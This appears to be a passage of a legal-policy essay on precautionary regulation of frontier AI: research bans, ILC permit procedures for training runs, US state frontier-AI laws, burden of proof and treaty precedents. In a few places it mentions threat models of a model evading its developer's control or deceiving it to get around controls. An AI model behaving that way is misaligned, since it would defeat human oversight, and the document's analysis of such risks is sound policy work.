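The precautionary argument for delaying publication is reasonable because a government can publish a withheld discovery later but can't take back one it has published. Delay keeps that choice open, and Sunstein recommends giving something up to preserve such options when harm is irreversible.

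But the option is worth much less if others are likely to make the same discovery. Suppose ten other groups are working on a method and each independently has a 10% chance of finding it in any year. The chance that none has found it is about 35% after one year (0.9^10) and about 12% after two. With only two other groups, those chances are 81% and about 66%. Secrecy therefore gains the most time when few people are looking, as with mirror bacteria, and much less in a crowded field such as AI.

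Defenders may need the same knowledge to repair weaknesses, and a regulator can't judge how dangerous a training method is without learning how it works. A possible compromise is to share the details only with people who need them, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Warnings about dangerous research can themselves spread dangerous knowledge. The scientists who opposed creating mirror bacteria published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why the bacteria could be dangerous and how people might eventually create them. Keeping quiet would have protected some of that information but left other researchers with no reason to stop.

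### Does a research ban preserve the uncertainty behind it?

A precautionary ban rests on uncertainty, and research is the usual way to reduce it, so critics can object that a ban on research prolongs the uncertainty that justified it. The restriction in the 2010 geoengineering decision lasts until there is an adequate scientific basis, so it would be open to this objection if it did not exempt small studies. In 2012 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity noted that significant gaps remained in the understanding of geoengineering's effects on biodiversity and invited governments to fill them, which governments could not have done if they had stopped all research.

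Supporters of a ban can reply that scientists often reduce uncertainty without building the dangerous thing. The collider's safety reviews relied on cosmic rays, which, according to Physics World, cause similar collisions at higher energies billions of times a second throughout the universe without destroying the Earth. Volcanic eruptions give climate scientists some evidence about particles in the stratosphere. Particles from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the planet by about half a degree. Biologists can test how immune cells respond to single mirror-image molecules without making a mirror bacterium.

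Indirect evidence can add up quickly. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a capability is dangerous, and that an indirect study is right 80% of the time. One reassuring result lowers their estimate to 20%, a second to about 6%, and a third to about 1.5%. This assumes the studies' errors are independent. If all three studies used small models, and the danger appears only in large ones, the second and third results would barely lower the estimate further.

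Geoengineering has the same problem. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that scientists could not fully test the effects of putting particles in the stratosphere without doing so at the scale of actual deployment. Scientists might learn from a small release how particles form and spread, but not how a permanent layer would affect the monsoon.

Under the cyberattack ban, researchers can still learn a lot indirectly. They already know what human attackers do to power grids, and they can test models on separate parts of an attack. They would find it harder to learn whether a defence would stop a model that can carry out the whole attack, because they could not lawfully build such a model to test the defence.

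The main uncertainty about self-improvement is whether each gain makes the next one easier or the gains gradually run out. Researchers could study this in models too weak to improve themselves significantly without approval, by measuring how much each generation contributes to the next. The ban would prevent them from checking whether the same pattern holds for the stronger models that people fear.

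The objection is therefore right about part of the uncertainty, and more so for self-improvement than for cyberattacks, but it does not defeat the case for either ban. A government can reasonably choose to stay uncertain rather than run an experiment that might cause an irreversible disaster. But it should then admit that the ban may be permanent, instead of promising to lift it once the science is settled.

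### Freedom of research and General Comment 25

Research also has legal protection. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and, as Arvidsson notes, requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China and the United Kingdom are parties to the covenant. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has signed but never ratified it, so it is not bound by the covenant. American researchers have to rely mainly on the constitutional protection of speech.

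Under Article 4 of the covenant, a state may limit this freedom only by law, in a way compatible with the nature of the right, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The committee that monitors the covenant interpreted these conditions in General Comment 25 (2020), which does not bind states but carries considerable weight. In the committee's view, a limit must be proportionate, and a state must choose the least restrictive measure that would reasonably achieve its aim. A state that restricts the content of research has a particularly heavy burden of justification.

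General Comment 25 also contains a version of the precautionary principle. When an action or policy may lead to unacceptable harm to the public or the environment, states should act to avoid or reduce that harm, even if full scientific certainty is lacking. The committee counts harm as unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate regard for the human rights of the people affected.

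This wording is much more useful for AI than Principle 15 because it covers harm to the public as well as to the environment, and it appears in a document about science and technology in general. It is also better authority for applying precaution to AI than General Comment 36, which endorsed precaution in a passage about environmental threats. A blackout that shut down hospitals would threaten life, and a permanent loss of human control would be irreversible.

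The committee was more careful about research. It acknowledged that applying precaution to research is sometimes controversial and warned that the principle should not prevent scientific progress that benefits humanity. Any restriction on research must still meet the conditions in Article 4. In controversial cases, the committee wants the risks made public so that society can decide, through open and informed debate, whether to accept them.

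A government defending the cyberattack ban under these rules would have to explain why a company that runs a power grid may not build an attack model on isolated computers to test its own defences. If isolation is reliable, a complete ban would be hard to defend as the least restrictive measure. The self-improvement ban is easier to defend, because a single containment failure might be irreversible. The government would still need evidence that containment is likely to fail, and a ban on publishing training methods would be even harder to justify.

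The committee's preference for public debate also conflicts with keeping dangerous results secret. A parliament can tell the public that a model could break into power grids and still withhold the method. But if officials keep the important evidence secret, citizens have to trust the officials' judgement, and researchers whose work is restricted can't properly challenge the reasons.

Arvidsson concludes that an absolute ban on research will rarely be appropriate, but would restrict research when there are reasonable doubts about whether an assessment of existential risk is reliable. A reviewer would check the assessment for weak theory, scientific errors, neglect and bias, without having to decide how likely the disaster is. An AI developer that assesses the safety of its own model has a conflict of interest, so this test could justify stopping a project until independent scientists had examined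 it. The developer could then resume work if the new assessment proved reliable, whereas neither sample ban would let it continue.

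## What can precaution require short of a ban, and what else could support a ban?

Environmental law has well-developed procedures for letting a risky project go ahead under supervision. Before approving a project, a government has to find out about it, examine it, and tell neighbouring countries. These procedures transfer to AI more easily than a prohibition does, because a government can follow them before anyone knows how dangerous the project is.

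### The procedural duties, applied to a training run

The International Law Commission set out these duties in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles cover only harm with physical consequences, so many AI dangers may fall outside them, but governments could adopt the same steps for AI anyway. Precaution is already part of the articles, since according to the commentary, appropriate measures can include acting out of "abundant caution" without full scientific certainty.

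Suppose a company plans to spend three months training a model much larger than any before it. The government's first duty is to know about the plan. It has a continuing duty to identify risky activities, including those that people don't yet recognise as dangerous, so it can't simply wait for companies to announce a risk. It might require them to report large purchases or rentals of computing power.

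The company would then need permission before starting, and again before any major change. The Commission's examples of major changes include new production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. For a model, a major change might be connecting it to the internet during training or letting it run experiments on its own successor. The company would also need permission before making a harmless activity risky, for example by further training an ordinary programming model to break into industrial controls. Activities that began before the rules also need permission, so older models would need it too.

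If the company breaks the terms, the government can withdraw its permission and, where appropriate, prohibit the activity. This is the closest the articles come to a ban. A government could go further and refuse permission for every model able to break into infrastructure, but the articles leave that choice to the government. Such a refusal would have much the same effect as the cyberattack ban.

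Any decision on permission must be based on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states. The company would normally write the assessment, and the Commission presumes that the government will appoint an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for the conclusions. Engineers can predict fairly well what a smelter of a given size will emit, but AI developers learn much of what a model can do only by training it. The first assessment, made before training, would therefore be a forecast based on smaller models, and a sensible permit would require more tests at set points during training.

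If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding. At Trail, the state to notify was obvious, but a model that can attack power grids could affect any country with a grid. For activities already under way, the commentary suggests sharing information through international organisations when many states might be affected, and an AI agency could send the first notice in the same way. Six months is also a long delay for a company whose competitors may release several models in that time.

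A government may withhold information that is vital to national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. It must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. This rule would suit AI quite well, since a full risk assessment might explain how to carry out an attack.

The affected states can then ask for consultations. Both sides must look for a fair balance of interests, considering the degree of risk, the activity's importance to the home state, and whether a safer alternative exists. If they cannot agree, the home state may go ahead, provided it takes the other states' interests into account. The Commission rejected a stricter rule because it would have given the affected states a veto.

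A state that received no notice can ask for a new assessment if it has documented reasons for concern, not just "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension." If that state asks, the home state must, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period while the two governments consult. A foreign government might therefore get a training run paused, but not cancelled.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by authorising a pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina without first giving the notice their 1975 treaty required. But Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river unlawfully, so the court let the mill keep operating and treated the finding against Uruguay as a sufficient remedy. The court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned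 industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, which gives assessment some of the firmest legal support of any procedural duty.

The duty to share information can continue after an activity ends if the activity leaves behind something that needs monitoring. The Commission's example is nuclear waste. A training run leaves behind a model, which somebody could steal or alter years later.

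### Three American laws

Three US states have passed laws that impose some of these duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, reproduces. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

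- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The laws therefore address much the same dangers as the two sample bans, but they do not prohibit either ability.

| Duty in the Commission's articles | Closest duty in the state laws |
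|---|---|
| Identify risky activities | New York and Illinois require large developers to register |
| Authorise them in advance | None |
| Assess the risk | Developers assess their own models and publish summaries |
| Have an authority evaluate the assessment | None, though Illinois requires an independent audit of compliance |
| Notify other states and wait for a reply | None |
| Consult them on request | None |
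| Share information while the activity continues | Developers report serious incidents to state officials |
| Inform the public | Large developers publish their safety frameworks |

Registration differs from authorisation, though the two can look alike. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers such things as the company's owners, addresses and contact people. A developer that files it and pays its share of the office's costs doesn't need anyone's approval for the model itself. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

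The laws require risk assessments but largely leave their content to the developers. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and publishes a summary of the results no later than the model's release. The model already exists by then, so a rule on development would have to apply earlier. Large developers must also send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries are particularly relevant to self-improvement, because a company would probably use a model for AI research before releasing it, if it released it at all.

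Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers report. It requires a third-party audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), starting January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Earlier drafts of New York's law also included third-party audits, but the final version left them out (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

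An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The bill has them assess whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports and whether its internal controls are adequate, but not whether the model is safe. A developer could pass the audit with a model able to black out a city, as long as the developer had followed its own framework and described the risk honestly.

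Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An incident can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reportable incidents in New York include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such reporting is precautionary because it warns officials before any damage occurs.

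Officials who receive the warning do not have to pass it on. California's may send reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, and New York's may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. None of the three laws requires notice to another country. Under international law that duty would fall on the United States as a whole, so a federal law would be the natural place to require it.

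### Who has to prove what?

These procedures don't determine what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Usually the project goes ahead unless the government or another state can show that it is dangerous enough to stop. The strongest version of precaution reverses this burden of proof.

The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains an early version of this rule. Proponents of an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If people do not fully understand the potential harm, the activity should not proceed. The Charter is not a treaty, and the United States voted against it.

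Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice made the best-known judicial argument for reversing the burden of proof in 1995. France had announced new underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand asked the court to reopen a case from the 1970s. The court refused because the old case was about atmospheric tests. Weeramantry dissented, reasoning that a country threatened with irreversible damage may be unable to prove the danger because the other side has most of the information. On this view, France should have had to show that the tests were safe.

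The court rejected a similar argument in *Pulp Mills*, where Argentina maintained that Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. The judges accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the 1975 treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. They still expected Uruguay to provide the evidence it had.

Weeramantry's reasoning applies well to AI companies, because they too hold most of the evidence. But the court's expectation in *Pulp Mills* points to a milder solution than making a company prove safety. If the company has to give regulators its evidence, they can try to prove the danger themselves. The duty would also have to include testing, because regulators would still be at a disadvantage if the company had avoided running the most revealing tests.

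Druzin and colleagues prefer a full reversal of the burden of proof, under which a company could sell an AI product only if its risks were fully understood. The international cases do not prevent a country from adopting such a rule at home, since they concern what states must prove against each other. The familiar example of a reversed burden is medicine, where a company must show that its drug works and is safe enough before selling it. Companies regularly succeed because regulators ask them to show that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular group of patients, without requiring them to understand every effect of the drug.

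An AI developer's chances would likewise depend on the standard. A company that tested its own power grid with an attack model on isolated computers might well succeed if it only had to show that the benefits outweighed the potential damage. But it would fail if it had to show full understanding, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large model produces its behaviour.

A standard between these two would set a maximum failure rate, but even that can require a lot of testing. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. The limit that Price borrowed from aviation, one in 10 million, would require about 30 million.

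| Maximum failure rate | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

For the cyberattack ban, a developer could run thousands of automated attempts to get a model out of an isolated network, though the result would be reliable only if the tests resembled real attacks. Repeated trials are much less useful for self-improvement, because a single failure with a strong model might be the disaster the test was meant to rule out.

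A reversed burden of proof with a standard no developer can currently meet has the same immediate effect as a ban. Unlike the self-improvement ban, its effect would end without new legislation if a developer could prove that it had a reliable way to contain the model. That prospect gives companies a reason to fund containment research, but also a reason to present weak evidence as strong, and the regulator would need enough expertise to notice.

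### A ban by agreement

States can prohibit an AI capability by treaty without showing that precaution is customary law, that it applies to software, or that the feared harm is physical. The treaty's preamble could mention precaution as the motive, but the legal obligation would come from the states' consent.

States have usually created environmental bans by agreeing to specific prohibitions. Pemmaraju describes a 1996 review of state practice, done when the Commission was considering harm to areas outside any state's control. States had protected these areas by prohibiting the use of identified harmful substances or by banning activities in certain places. The Commission's articles left such prohibitions for states to negotiate. A state breaches international law simply by violating a prohibition it has accepted, so other states need not show that it failed to take reasonable care.

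A government acting alone on its own territory needs even less authority. *Third Leg of the Tripod* points out that states could arguably always take precautions at home, and that a distinct right to do so matters mostly when it conflicts with other states' rights. For example, a country that refused to admit a foreign AI model might need to defend the refusal under trade law.

A treaty has the disadvantage of binding only the states that join, and states can be slow to consent. The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on the 2001 articles, although the articles mostly provide for permits, notices and talks.

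### Blinding lasers

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons shows that states can agree on a ban before a weapon is widely used. By the mid-1990s several countries had worked on lasers that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale, but armies had not widely fielded them. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several governments campaigned for a ban. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it.

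The protocol was precautionary in its timing, but it involved little scientific uncertainty, because it was well known that a strong laser could destroy a retina. Much of the danger behind the cyberattack ban is also well known. The danger behind the self-improvement ban is less certain, so the protocol is weaker evidence that states would agree to that ban.

The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it doesn't forbid developing or possessing them. A similar rule for AI would stop a government from using or exporting an attack model, but would let it keep one.

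The protocol's definition could still be useful. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and these lasers can blind people by accident. The protocol exempts such accidents but requires states to take all feasible precautions to avoid them. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit models that developers specifically train to attack infrastructure, and require precautions for general models that acquire that ability as a side effect. Defenders would keep most of the tools they need. However, a general model may be just as dangerous as a specialised one, and a developer could describe its attack model as general.

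### The purpose test for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better precedent for a ban on development because its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain what it prohibits. They must also prevent anyone under their jurisdiction, including private companies, from doing so. Nearly every state has joined.

The convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government that produces tonnes of it can't plausibly claim the same purpose. Because the convention uses this test instead of a list of organisms, it also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or created in 1972, and the parties need not amend it whenever biology advances.

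A purpose test would solve one of the main problems with the cyberattack ban. It would let a company develop an attack model to find weaknesses in its own power grid, but prohibit a criminal group from developing the same model. The rule could also limit access to a model, much as the convention limits quantity. A defensive purpose might justify one copy on an isolated computer, but not an attack service open to any customer. This rule would be narrower than the sample ban. Its justification would have to come from outside environmental precaution, because Principle 15 has no test for separating protective from hostile uses of the same thing.

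The same test would make the self-improvement ban ineffective. A company that lets a model improve itself to cure diseases would pass because its purpose is peaceful, but the model could still escape control.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer model for a ban on AI self-improvement. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. The Soviet Union had used nuclear explosions to dig a reservoir and put out gas-well fires, but a government can also learn how to build better weapons from a peaceful explosion. The treaty has not taken effect because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

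Agreement also does not ensure compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect than a model's ability to improve itself. Instruments around the world can pick up the shock waves from an underground explosion, and they have recorded North Korea's tests even though the test-ban treaty is not in force. No instrument can detect from abroad that a model has gained this ability, so the parties to an AI treaty would need access to each other's data centres.
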